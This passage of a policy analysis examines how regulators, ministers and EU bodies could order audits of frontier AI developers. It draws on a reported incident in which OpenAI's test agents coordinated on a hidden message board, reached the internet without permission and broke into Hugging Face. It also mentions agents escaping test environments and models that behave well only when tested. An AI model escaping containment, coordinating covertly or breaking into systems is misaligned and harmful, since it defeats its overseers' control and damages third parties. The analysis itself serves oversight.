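| 12–26 May | OpenAI's agents began leaving messages on an internal service and later reached the internet without permission | OpenAI, where an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board; they let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
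| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage; OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service | OpenAI, although the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent | The public, but not which developer was responsible |
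| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert, connected its agents to the attack and disclosed the connection | OpenAI, then the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The public, which now learned of the warnings in May and June |

Before 16 July, no regulator could have acted unless someone at OpenAI had come forward or the law had required a report. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty might have produced a report around the start of June, more than five weeks before the intrusion. But reporting duties depend on staff recognising what they have seen. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, though colleagues had noticed it weeks earlier. A June report might have described an agent that briefly got online, with no sign of a coordinated group.

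The observation in late May probably justified questions to OpenAI and an order to keep records. By 5 July, the same service had been involved in unauthorised internet access, an alert about the message board and an outage caused by the agents, all within six weeks. A regulator that knew all this would have had good grounds for a narrow audit of how OpenAI isolated its tests. These judgements are easier to make now. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts came to nothing.

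On 16 July the regulator would have had strong evidence of a serious incident but no company to name. Hugging Face had said that an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack from end to end, as Arnold and Llerena recount in a legal commentary. Ordering an audit of every developer would have been excessive, but there are so few that the regulator could reasonably have asked each one to check for a connection to the attack. OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, and might have made it sooner if someone had asked it to check.

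After 21 July there was clearly enough evidence to justify an audit, but its scope was harder to decide. OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the warnings in May and June. A regulator drafting an order in late July could easily have made the same mistake, because those warnings did not become public until a month later. In competition law, the body that refers a case for investigation can widen the terms of reference while the investigation is under way. An audit order should also allow its scope to be widened when auditors find earlier signs of the fault.

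### Events that could trigger an audit

**Serious incidents** are the strongest reason to order an audit, provided the term isn't defined too narrowly. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency-services official acknowledged that California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, according to Mission Local. The law covers catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold may suit an order to shut a model down, but it is much too high for an order to find out what went wrong. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the regulator should have to order an audit or publish its reasons for not doing so.

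**Near misses** show that something failed, but not how much harm would have followed. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of three kinds of event even if they caused no harm: loss of control, unauthorised access to model weights, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. All three are sensible grounds for an audit, but an automatic audit after every near miss would give staff a reason to record fewer of them. The regulator should look at what stopped the event, because a control that worked as planned is partly reassuring.

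A single event can also show one control working and another failing. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. On those facts, an auditor should spend little time on detection and a lot on why nobody stopped the run sooner.

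**Capability thresholds** are levels of ability at which a model could do serious damage. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra model had hit a critical safety threshold. Faults in a model's safeguards matter more once it crosses a threshold, but crossing one is not evidence of a fault. It therefore supports auditing every developer whose model reaches that level. To single out one of them, the regulator also needs a reason to doubt its safeguards. Developers usually test their own models, so if a high score triggers an audit, they have a reason to test less thoroughly.

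**Departures from a published safety framework** are easier to prove because the developer has put its promises in writing. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, these summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If a summary relies on tests being isolated from the internet and an incident then shows that they were not, the mismatch is specific and documented enough to deserve an audit. Missing a deadline for a routine document is not enough. Developers also revise their frameworks, sometimes for good reasons, and a regulator that treated every change as suspicious would soon lead them to write much vaguer ones.

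**Whistleblower reports** may be the only way for a regulator to learn of a fault before it affects outsiders. The employee's logs are a strong example because they give times and addresses that someone else can check against network records. A general complaint that managers don't care about safety is harder to act on, though several from different teams would be worth pursuing. First-hand access and a checkable claim should matter more to the regulator than motive, since an employee with a grudge can have genuine logs.

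**Disputed evaluations** arise when, for example, a developer finds its safeguards adequate in testing and a public institute does not. This is not yet evidence that the developer is wrong, because the two teams may have tested different versions, or one may have spent ten times as long trying to break the model. The easiest next step is for both to test the same version under agreed conditions. If they still disagree, or the developer refuses, the regulator has good grounds for sending in an auditor with more access.

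### A worked threshold

A simple calculation can show how much suspicion justifies an audit. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.

Let *p* be the chance that the developer has a serious undetected fault, *r* the chance that an audit gets it fixed, *L* the loss to be expected if it is not fixed, and *C* the cost of the audit. Without an audit, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, plus the cost *C*. The audit is worth ordering when the reduction in expected loss is greater than its cost:

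*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

*C* should include the auditors' fees, the developer's staff time, and any delay to its work. *r* is the chance that auditors find the fault and the developer then corrects it. *L* is an average over the possible outcomes, including the possibility that nothing happens.

Suppose the audit costs £5 million and has an even chance of getting a fault fixed. If the fault would cause a £2 billion loss, the audit is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 0.5 per cent. For a £100 million loss, the chance must exceed 10 per cent. The last column of the table shows what happens if the audit is much less effective, perhaps because the developer withholds access.

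| Illustrative loss | Chance of a fault needed if *r* = 0.5 | Chance of a fault needed if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 10% | 50% |
| £500 million | 2% | 10% |
| £2 billion | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| £10 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Justifying a weak audit takes five times as much suspicion, so a regulator that can't secure proper access should hesitate to order one. Justifying a narrow audit can take much less. If the audit costs £500,000, has a one-in-five chance of getting the fault fixed and addresses a possible loss of £100 million, it is justified once the chance of a fault exceeds 2.5 per cent.

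Developers will often respond to suspicion by pointing to a test that their model passed. How much this proves depends on how often faulty models pass too. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious fault. Suppose that 60 per cent of the faulty models and 95 per cent of the sound ones pass. Then 60 of the 915 models that pass are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10 per cent to about 6.6 per cent.

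If the possible loss is £100 million, that result would bring the chance of a fault down to 6.6 per cent, below the 10 per cent needed to justify the £5 million audit. If the possible loss is £2 billion, the audit would still be justified, because 6.6 per cent is 13 times the 0.5 per cent needed. Getting below 0.5 per cent would take seven clean results from independent tests, and in practice tests often miss the same faults. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would pass nearly every time, so its clean results would be almost no evidence that it has no fault.

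A failed test is far more informative than a passed one. In the same example, 40 faulty models and 45 sound ones fail, so a failure raises the chance that a model is faulty from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. A regulator that learns of one failure among several passes should therefore give the failure more weight than any single pass.

### The objection that a large loss justifies anything

If *L* is large enough, the formula justifies almost any audit. With an assumed loss of £1 trillion, the £5 million audit is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds one in 100,000. Nobody can tell whether the real chance at a particular developer is above that figure. An official who wanted to harass a company could therefore justify an audit by picking a frightening enough scenario.

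A remote chance of an enormous loss can justify an audit, but that reasoning applies about equally to every frontier developer. On its own, it supports recurring audits, which need no trigger. An order against a named developer should also require specific evidence, meaning an event, document or test result that makes a serious fault more likely there than at comparable companies. This requirement protects the developer from a speculative order, and it makes auditors more likely to find a fault because they know what to look for.

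The order should be limited in scope for the same reason. Evidence that agents got out of a test environment justifies examining how the developer isolates and monitors its tests, but not reading its plans for its next product. Without such a limit, the cost *C* has no upper limit, and it includes the audits of other developers that the same few auditors could have done instead.

Requiring specific evidence can favor secretive developers, who produce less of it. A company that keeps poor logs and reports nothing could look safer than one that reports every near miss. The regulator can partly correct for this by asking questions before it has enough evidence for an audit, and by treating an unexplained refusal or an evasive answer as evidence, much as the EU's AI Act does.

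## Ministers who can order an inquiry the regulator refused

Section 132 of the Enterprise Act 2002 lets a British minister order a market investigation that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has declined to start. This is probably the best existing model for overriding an AI safety regulator, because the minister has to meet the same evidence test as the CMA and doesn't run the inquiry.

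Ministers had a much larger role before the *Enterprise Act 2002*. The Act's explanatory notes describe a system in which the Secretary of State could order a monopoly inquiry independently, had a limited veto over the regulator's own references and decided what to do about the findings. Those inquiries applied a broad "public interest" test, which the Act replaced with a competition test. The Act left ministers only a "reserve power" to order inquiries.

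### Section 132 step by step

A minister can use the power in two situations. In the first, the CMA has decided not to make a reference and the minister is "not satisfied" with that decision. *Enterprise Act 2002, Section 132* (2002) does not require the minister to show that the CMA made a mistake or ignored evidence, so disagreeing with the decision is enough to meet this condition.

In the second situation, the CMA has not decided. The minister must first have given it information that the minister considers relevant, and must not be satisfied that it will decide within a period that the minister considers reasonable. The explanatory notes describe a stricter condition, in which the minister must be satisfied that a timely decision is unlikely, but the statute prevails over the notes.

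Amendments that took effect in 2014 made the power harder to use. The CMA now publishes a formal notice when it starts a market study, its preliminary inquiry. Once it has, the minister can't challenge a decision against a reference until the time allowed for the study has run out. Under the second condition, the original *Enterprise Act 2002* (2002) let the minister act if the regulator seemed unlikely to decide in time whether to make a reference. That condition now applies only if the CMA seems unlikely to decide in time whether to publish a market study notice, so the minister can't use it once a study has begun.

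The CMA can prevent the minister from intervening for up to 12 months by opening a market study. That delay is tolerable in a competition case, but a frontier developer might release three major models in that time. An AI regulator could block an override, even unintentionally, by opening a slow inquiry into the employee's logs.

Once the entry conditions are met, the minister must also have the same reasonable grounds for suspicion that section 131 requires of the CMA. Disliking a company or thinking an inquiry would be popular isn't enough. Section 132 also rules out a reference in a few cases, such as when another reference on the same matter under a different section is unfinished.

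The minister sends the case to the chair of the CMA, who sets up a group to investigate it. The members come from an independent panel, so the people who refused the reference don't decide the outcome. Until 2014 two organisations shared the work. The Office of Fair Trading decided on references, and the Competition Commission investigated them. The CMA now does both jobs. An AI regulator will probably also be a single organisation, and a small one, so an override would achieve little if the case went back to the same specialists who had closed it.

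After making the reference, the minister has little control over the inquiry. The investigators decide whether competition is suffering and what remedies to impose, unless the minister has formally intervened on a ground such as national security. The minister must publish reasons for the reference and receives a copy of the final report. But the minister can later widen or narrow the reference after consulting the investigators. A minister under pressure from a company could perhaps narrow an inquiry until it no longer covered the issue the company wanted to avoid. An AI statute should let the minister widen an audit freely but narrow it only if the auditors agree.

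A further amendment now lets a minister refer the same conduct in several markets at once, which could be useful for AI. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, the Israeli firm Irregular was evaluating the AI agents in more than one of the 2026 escapes from test environments. If the firm's test environments had a common weakness, a single inquiry across its clients would be quicker than separate audits that each had to find it.

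### What the lack of use shows

There is no well-known case of a minister using section 132. Two of the most prominent market investigations, into energy supply and cloud computing, began with references from the sector regulators Ofgem and Ofcom.

The empty record has several possible explanations. The power may work well as a threat, since a regulator that knows a minister can overrule it has a reason to take the minister's evidence seriously, and a private conversation may settle the matter. Alternatively, ministers may have agreed with the regulators, or found it easier to apply pressure informally than to take a formal step that requires published reasons.

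The record suggests that ministers have not used section 132 to harass companies, but this is only modest evidence of how they would use a similar power over AI companies, which are fewer and which ministers care more about. Nobody has seen how the section works when a minister and a regulator seriously disagree, so an AI law modelled on it would rely on an untested design.

### Directions that return the case to the regulator

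Other countries let a minister order the regulator itself to investigate. Section 14 of Australia's ASIC Act 2001 lets the minister direct the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services, to investigate a particular matter. The minister must believe an investigation is in the public interest. In Canada, section 10 of the Competition Act requires the Commissioner of Competition to begin an inquiry when the minister directs one.

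Both powers are easier to use than section 132. A belief about the public interest is a looser condition than reasonable suspicion, and the Canadian minister does not have to wait for a refusal. The regulator already has investigators and legal powers, so it can begin work quickly.

The weakness of a direction is that it returns the case to the regulator, which may have just refused it. If the regulator refused because it was short of staff, a direction gets the case investigated sooner but delays other work. If its leaders thought the complaint was worthless, they may do the minimum. Directed to investigate the employee's logs, they might just write to the developer again and get another reassuring reply. An AI statute could provide for directions with extra funding when the regulator is short of staff, and for outside investigators when its leaders have dismissed the complaint.

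### Canada's bill and a minister who regulates

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have made the minister the first-line regulator. Under section 15, a minister with reasonable grounds to believe that a company had breached certain duties in the Act could have ordered it to conduct an audit or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

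Section 15 is the clearest example of a power to order an AI audit for cause, but it required "reasonable grounds to believe" that there had been a breach of the Act. That is normally a higher standard than reasonable grounds to suspect, and the employee's logs could show dangerous behaviour without showing that the developer had broken any rule. The minister could also have let the company audit itself, which would not count as an audit in the sense used here.

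Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised the arrangement because the minister responsible for enforcing the Act was also responsible for promoting the industry. This conflict is worse when the minister is the first-line regulator than when the minister only holds a reserve power. Under section 132, a minister who favours an industry can fail to overrule the regulator, but the regulator can still act on its own. If the minister had been reluctant to act under AIDA, only a court could have stepped in.

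### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain has moved towards giving ministers their own powers over AI incidents, after first resisting the idea. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, updates security rules for essential services such as energy and health. In February 2026 an MP proposed amendments on reporting AI incidents. The minister asked him to withdraw them, saying the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and should not single out one source of risk, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*.

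The Hugging Face breach changed the debate. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on legal powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience. Mondaq reports that the government rejected a single regulator. Ministers then made promises about AI safeguards in October. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the promises contained no new regulatory power and no new duty on developers, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026).

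On 19 October the government tabled an AI clause of its own. The clause is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would fill in the details through secondary legislation (rules made under an Act) after a consultation with industry.

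Commentators disagree about how broad the clause is. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thinks it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and penalise those that refuse. She argues that if an energy company or data centre used a developer's model, the developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the Bill. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a much narrower power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller works for HelmGuard, a company that monitors its own AI agents and may benefit from stricter rules, but his account fits the government's stated purpose better. Smith may be describing the most that later regulations could do.

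Even a broad power to inspect could not be used until those regulations were in place and, on Miller's reading, until an incident had occurred. He describes an agent at his own company that tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. Under the Bill, he says, reporting such a near miss would be voluntary. If the agents had reached other machines without causing an incident, the employee's logs might also fall outside the clause. Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

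The Lords added the clause to the Bill, and MPs have since debated it. The Bill was still "upcoming" the day after the Prime Minister's hearing on 30 November, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If the Bill passes, ministers will have a power that doesn't depend on a regulator's refusal, so the power will help most when no regulator has jurisdiction. But these accounts of the clause don't describe any duty on the minister to use it.

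A separate power in the Bill looks more like an override. The technology secretary could instruct regulators, or the organisations they supervise, to respond to credible cyber threats to national security. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) lists closer monitoring and separating high-risk networks as examples. These are protective measures rather than inquiries, so a minister might use them to protect a power station from an AI agent without learning why the agent had attacked it. The power also would not cover a frontier developer that no regulator supervises.

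Some members of Parliament want to go further and let ministers shut systems down. Alex Sobel's amendment would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems they use, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Operators would get as much notice as possible and could go to the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government resisted a similar amendment in the Lords, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". An audit can leave the system running, so that objection does not apply to it.

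### The American power to dismiss

In the United States, a president who wants an independent agency to investigate may be able to replace its leaders. Congress allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned whether a president may dismiss a commissioner without such a reason.

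A president who can dismiss commissioners can informally override their decisions, because commissioners who want to keep their jobs have a reason to open the inquiries he favours and close the ones he doesn't. Section 132 only lets ministers open inquiries, and they must have reasonable suspicion and publish their reasons. A dismissal also affects every case the agency handles, because an official who saw a colleague lose her job over one company will be careful with the next.

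The dispute matters less for the FRONTIER Act because the president can already fire the Secretary of Commerce at will. If Congress wanted a body to challenge a timid Secretary, it would have to choose one that the president could not easily control.

| Power | When the minister may act | Evidence required | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Enterprise Act, section 132 | After a refusal, or when a decision seems unlikely in time | Reasonable suspicion, as for the regulator | A separate group within the CMA |
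| Australia's ASIC Act, section 14 | At any time | The minister believes an investigation is in the public interest | The regulator |
| Canada's Competition Act, section 10 | At any time | No suspicion test for the minister | The regulator |
| Canada's AIDA, section 15 (lapsed) | At any time, as first-line regulator | Reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke its duties | The company or an independent auditor |
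| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, AI clause | On Miller's reading, after an incident involving loss of control of an agent | Left largely to later regulations | The government |

### Reasons to give ministers the power

Voters can remove a government, and members of Parliament can question a minister in public about a particular decision. Few regulators face as much pressure. Public questioning can help, as when a single question from Onwurah showed that the minister had no ready example of what the clause was for. A minister who decided against an audit would have to defend that choice if the developer's agents later attacked a hospital.

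That accountability depends on Parliament knowing about the decision. On 10 February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise ministers' directions under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, even when national security required redactions. The minister said yes. Two weeks later Spencer raised the answer again on a point of order, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). A one-word assurance in committee is a much weaker safeguard than a statutory duty.

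Ministers may also see evidence that a regulator doesn't. AISI wrote to the Prime Minister in late November that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A regulator might think one employee's logs unremarkable because it didn't know, as a minister might, that addresses in them had also appeared in an attack on a government department.

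This is a good reason for a reserve power, but also for sharing the evidence with the regulator first, as section 132 requires when the regulator has not yet decided. Many disagreements will disappear once the government and the regulator have read the same material. If the intelligence is too secret for the regulator's staff, the government should clear a few of them to see it.

Speed is a less convincing argument for a reserve power. A minister can sign an order in an afternoon, but that saves little time if the regulator then has to find auditors or the government has to write regulations. The government tabled a clause about three months after the Hugging Face breach was disclosed, and the clause still needed secondary legislation. A reserve power will be fast only if Parliament has already settled the evidence test, the auditors' rights and the budget.

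### Objections and safeguards

Ministers may favour companies whose investment they want. Private investors have committed £45 billion to British data centres since July 2024, according to Mondaq's briefing on the Bill, and ministers would not want to be blamed for driving that money away. Ministers also deal directly with the companies' leaders. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the weekend before his November hearing. LBC reports that he pressed them about the pace of AI progress, so the contact need not mean favouritism. But he might find it hard to order an audit of a company if its chief executive had just agreed to build in his constituency.

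The main safeguard is to let the minister start an inquiry but not stop, suspend or narrow one. A minister who favours a company can then at most leave the regulator's decision as it was. The statute should also keep other routes to an audit open after a minister refuses, or developers will lobby for an early refusal.

The opposite danger is that a minister could order an audit to retaliate against a developer that had criticised the government, or threaten an audit to extract an unrelated concession. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote* that Baroness Kidron, in a debate on a different bill, objected to "one person in one department having absolute power" to rewrite online safety rules. The government replied that flexibility was essential in a fast-moving field. A power to order an audit needs less of that flexibility than a power to rewrite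 rules, because the minister is deciding about one company on existing evidence.

Holding the minister to the same evidence test as the regulator would prevent the crudest abuses. The minister would need specific evidence of a serious fault at the named developer, and would have to publish as much of it as secrecy allowed. An independent investigator would limit what a hostile minister could gain, because the audit might clear the developer. The investigation would still cost money and cast suspicion on the developer, which should therefore be able to ask a court to check the order.

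Industrial policy can bias ministers for or against ordering an audit. Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, so new powers could delay access to them. She cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Her concern is reasonable, but the British delays occurred without any power to audit a model. An audit for cause should also affect far fewer releases than a rule that applies to every model. The greater risk may be that a government with a favoured domestic developer audits only that developer's foreign rivals. If ministers published their reasons, others could compare how they had treated similar incidents, which would help to expose such favouritism.

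Choosing a minister from outside the department that sponsors an industry would reduce the influence of both favouritism and industrial policy. In British statutes, "the Secretary of State" can legally mean anyone who holds that title, so section 132 isn't tied to that department. An AI statute could go further and give the power to a minister responsible for security, who has less to gain from announcing a new data centre. That minister might have closer ties to intelligence agencies that use the same models, so the change wouldn't remove every conflict of interest.

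The hardest objection to answer is that ministers may be as reluctant as the regulator. The British government opposed AI-specific reporting in February and changed course after a widely publicised breach. American pressure can also make ministers reluctant. After the American request in September to withhold new models from AISI, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, worked with the White House to keep the institute's access, according to TechRadar. A minister in such talks would think carefully before ordering an audit of either company, even if the employee's logs were strong evidence.

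None of the safeguards against an overactive minister helps when a minister fails to act. Requiring ministers to answer publicly by a fixed date would help a little, because they find a written refusal harder to defend than silence. Parliament could also be told whenever the regulator turns down a case the minister raised. To cover ministers who still do nothing, someone else must also have the power to order an inquiry.

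### What an AI version of section 132 would say

The draft below keeps the structure of section 132 and changes the parts that suit AI badly. The time limits are suggestions.

1. **When the minister may act.** The minister may order an audit of a frontier developer if the regulator has refused to investigate, or has not decided within 30 days of receiving the minister's evidence. The minister may also act if the regulator's inquiry leaves out the suspected fault, or if the regulator says that it has no power to investigate.
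2. **Evidence.** The minister must have reasonable grounds to suspect a serious fault in the developer's models, security or practices. The grounds must include specific evidence about that developer. Nobody needs to have suffered harm, and the developer need not have broken a rule.
3. **Records.** When the minister sends the evidence to the regulator, the minister may order the developer to keep relevant records for 90 days.
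4. **Investigator.** An independent panel appoints the auditors. Neither the minister nor anyone who took part in the regulator's refusal may choose them, direct their work or edit their findings.
5. **Scope.** The order states the question that the auditors must answer and gives them the access they need to answer it. The minister may widen the order if new evidence justifies it, but may narrow it only with the auditors' agreement.
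6. **No power to stop.** The minister may not cancel or suspend the audit, or prevent the regulator or any other body from starting its own.
7. **Reasons.** The minister must publish the reasons for the order within 14 days and notify Parliament on the same day. A parliamentary committee with security clearance receives anything the minister has to leave out.
8. **Decisions not to act.** If the regulator refuses a case that the minister has raised, the minister must order an audit or publish reasons for not doing so within 30 days.

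The 30-day limit in the first clause replaces section 132's period, which is whatever the minister considers reasonable. The limit prevents a minister from demanding an answer overnight or waiting indefinitely. Thirty days may be too short for a regulator to investigate the logs, but the regulator only has to decide whether to open an investigation.

Letting the minister act while the regulator is running a narrow inquiry is riskier. A developer could have to answer similar questions from two teams, and a minister could claim that any inquiry had left something out. The draft therefore limits the minister to the fault the regulator left out. If the regulator was examining how the agents escaped from their test environment, the minister could order an audit of why staff had ignored earlier alerts, but not a second audit of the escape.

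Only the eighth clause puts pressure on a reluctant minister, and a minister could avoid it by never raising a case with the regulator. To close that gap, someone outside government would need the right to demand an answer.

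## Other regulators that can step in

If neither the first-line regulator nor ministers will act, another regulator may be able to. In banking and data protection, the EU has higher bodies that can correct a national regulator. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general have their own powers over AI companies, so they can act without correcting another regulator. The European cases show that a higher body can force a wider investigation, but that regulators can be reluctant to condemn one another.

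### How the European Banking Authority corrects a supervisor

National authorities supervise most of the EU's banks. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, can investigate a national supervisor for a "breach of Union law" if the supervisor fails to apply EU banking rules. Article 17 of Regulation 1093/2010 sets out the steps, and EUR-Lex publishes the regulation as amended.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
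|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | The EBA, after informing the national supervisor | None |
| Recommend what the supervisor must do | The EBA | Two months after the investigation starts |
| Say what it will do | The national supervisor | 10 working days after receiving the recommendation |
| Comply | The national supervisor | One month after receiving the recommendation |
| Issue a formal opinion if it has not complied | The European Commission | Three months after the recommendation, or four with an extension |
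| Say how it will follow the opinion | The national supervisor | 10 working days after receiving the opinion |
| Address a decision to the bank | The EBA | None, but only after the supervisor misses the opinion's deadline |

The Commission, the European Parliament, the Council, another national supervisor or the EBA's stakeholder group can ask the EBA to investigate. The EBA can also start an investigation itself, using well-substantiated information from the public. A bank employee with suspicious records could therefore go directly to the EBA instead of the national supervisor, and Article 17a requires the EBA to accept such reports from anonymous sources.

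If everyone uses the full time, the Commission's opinion comes six months after the investigation opens. If the supervisor ignores the opinion, the EBA can order the bank to do whatever the law requires, including stopping a practice. That order overrides the supervisor's earlier decisions. The EBA can issue it only if a timely remedy is necessary for fair competition or the integrity of the financial system, and only if the rule applies directly to banks. Many EU banking rules are in directives, which normally take effect through national law. The AI Act is a regulation that binds developers directly, so an AI version of the procedure would meet the second condition more easily.

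Article 17 is less suited to ordering an audit because the EBA investigates the supervisor's conduct and then tells the bank to obey a rule. The employee's logs may not show that a developer broke a rule, so a higher AI regulator would need the power to order an examination before anyone had established a breach.

### The vote on Danske Bank

The best-known use of Article 17 ended without a recommendation. MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) reports that €200 billion of Russian "dirty money" passed through Danske Bank's Tallinn branch. In September 2018 the Commission asked the EBA to investigate the Danish and Estonian supervisors. The EBA spent about five months on a preliminary inquiry, which has no deadline, before opening a formal investigation on 18 February 2019.

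A panel made up of the European Banking Authority (EBA) chair and six other members of its Board of Supervisors proposed finding that both authorities had breached EU law between 2007 and 2014. The full board rejected the proposal on 16 April, two days before the deadline for a recommendation. The EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), a letter to the Commission, gives the reasons. Some members accepted, with hindsight, that there had been failings but did not think they amounted to a breach. Many thought the legal duties were not "clear and unconditional" enough to support such a finding.

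These legal reasons are serious and matter for AI. If a statute says only that a regulator "may" investigate, a refusal will seldom be a breach of law, so a higher body with powers like Article 17's would have little to correct.

The board's voting members also had an interest in the outcome, because they are national supervisors. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, confirmed that the Danish and Estonian members had voted on their own cases. The EBA published the voting record only in October 2021, after MLex complained to the Ombudsman about the EBA's refusal to release it.

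Sven Giegold, a member of the European Parliament at the time, said that only one member state had supported the proposed finding. If Giegold is right, excluding the Danish and Estonian votes would not have changed the result. Most of the panel apparently didn't vote for its own draft. The Commission had already referred other cases to the EBA, so some members may have expected the board to judge their own supervision by the same standard.

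Pervenche Berès, who led the Parliament's work on reforming the EU's financial supervisors, accused the board's members of wanting to "bury the scandal and protect each other". According to social-ecologie.eu's *Danske Bank the scandal proves the urgent need of independent authorities*, she had proposed an executive board with independent members. The Danish supervisor, the FSA, replied that a rejected staff draft did not establish a breach, because only the board could do so. That is procedurally correct, but it does little to answer the complaint about who sat on the board.

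Such boards can sometimes criticise one of their own members. In 2018 the EBA's board found that Malta's financial regulator had broken EU law over Pilatus Bank, as MLex's *EBA's Danske Bank probe secrecy may be maladministration, EU ombudsman says* notes. Malta's representative voted in that case too.

### How the Data Protection Board widened an investigation

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has been more willing to overrule a member. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one national authority leads each cross-border case, usually the one in the country where the company has its European headquarters. For Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

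The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and any of them can file a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must show that the draft poses significant risks to people's rights. If the lead authority doesn't accept the objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a binding decision. The EDPB consists of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor.

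In 2018 the Austrian campaign group noyb began a series of complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) ruled on how Meta used ordinary personal data, but other authorities objected that it had not examined Meta's use of specially protected data, such as information about people's health. On 5 December 2022 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) told the DPC to investigate that use and draft new decisions. The DPC asked the EU's General Court to annul the instruction, arguing that the EDPB "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts", according to IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*.

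The court dismissed the challenge on 29 January 2025 in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025). It held that authorities can object to what a draft leaves out, because they cannot know whether the company broke the law if a question was not examined. The EDPB can therefore require an investigation to cover more, but it cannot tell the lead authority how to conduct it. Two-thirds of the EDPB's members must normally approve the instruction, although half can be enough in some circumstances if the chair agrees.

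The DPC also argued that the instruction undermined its independence. The court answered that an independent regulator can still be scrutinised, provided those who scrutinise it are independent too. A board of regulators meets that condition more easily than a minister.

The ruling now appears final. The DPC had two months and ten days to appeal, according to heise online's *EU court backs EU data protectors over Irish regulator*. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists these three cases as closed, while marking other rulings as under appeal, and the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records the proceedings as concluded.

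Winning in court did not guarantee a quick investigation, because the judges said the DPC need not put the extra work ahead of its other tasks unless the EDPB used a separate urgency procedure. Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, said the case was "starting from scratch again" after more than six years.

Companies can slow the process further by challenging decisions in court. Meta and WhatsApp have challenged the same three EDPB decisions, and the EDPB's report lists those cases as ongoing. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, confirmed on 10 February 2026 that a company can bring such a challenge directly (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). A higher body for AI would therefore need to set a deadline and require the developer to preserve its records from the start.

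### Why the two boards acted differently

Members of both boards had to judge colleagues. The EBA's members had to decide whether two supervisors had broken the law, while the EDPB's members had only to decide whether an investigation had left something out. Telling a colleague to look further is much easier than accusing one of breaking the law, particularly if the accuser could later face the same accusation.

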